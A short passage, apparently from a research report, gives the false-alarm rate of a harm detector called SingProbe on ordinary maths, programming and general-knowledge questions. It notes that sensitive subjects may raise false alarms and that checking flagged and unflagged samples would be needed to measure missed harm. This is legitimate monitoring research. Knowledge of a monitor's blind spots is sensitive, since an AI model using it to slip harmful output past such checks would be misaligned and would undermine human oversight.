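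SingProbe flagged an average of 0.01% of responses to ordinary questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. This low rate is encouraging for everyday use, but such questions rarely involve sensitive subjects, where false alarms are more likely. To measure performance in deployment, a company would need to check a sample of flagged responses for false alarms and a much larger sample of unflagged ones for missed harm.
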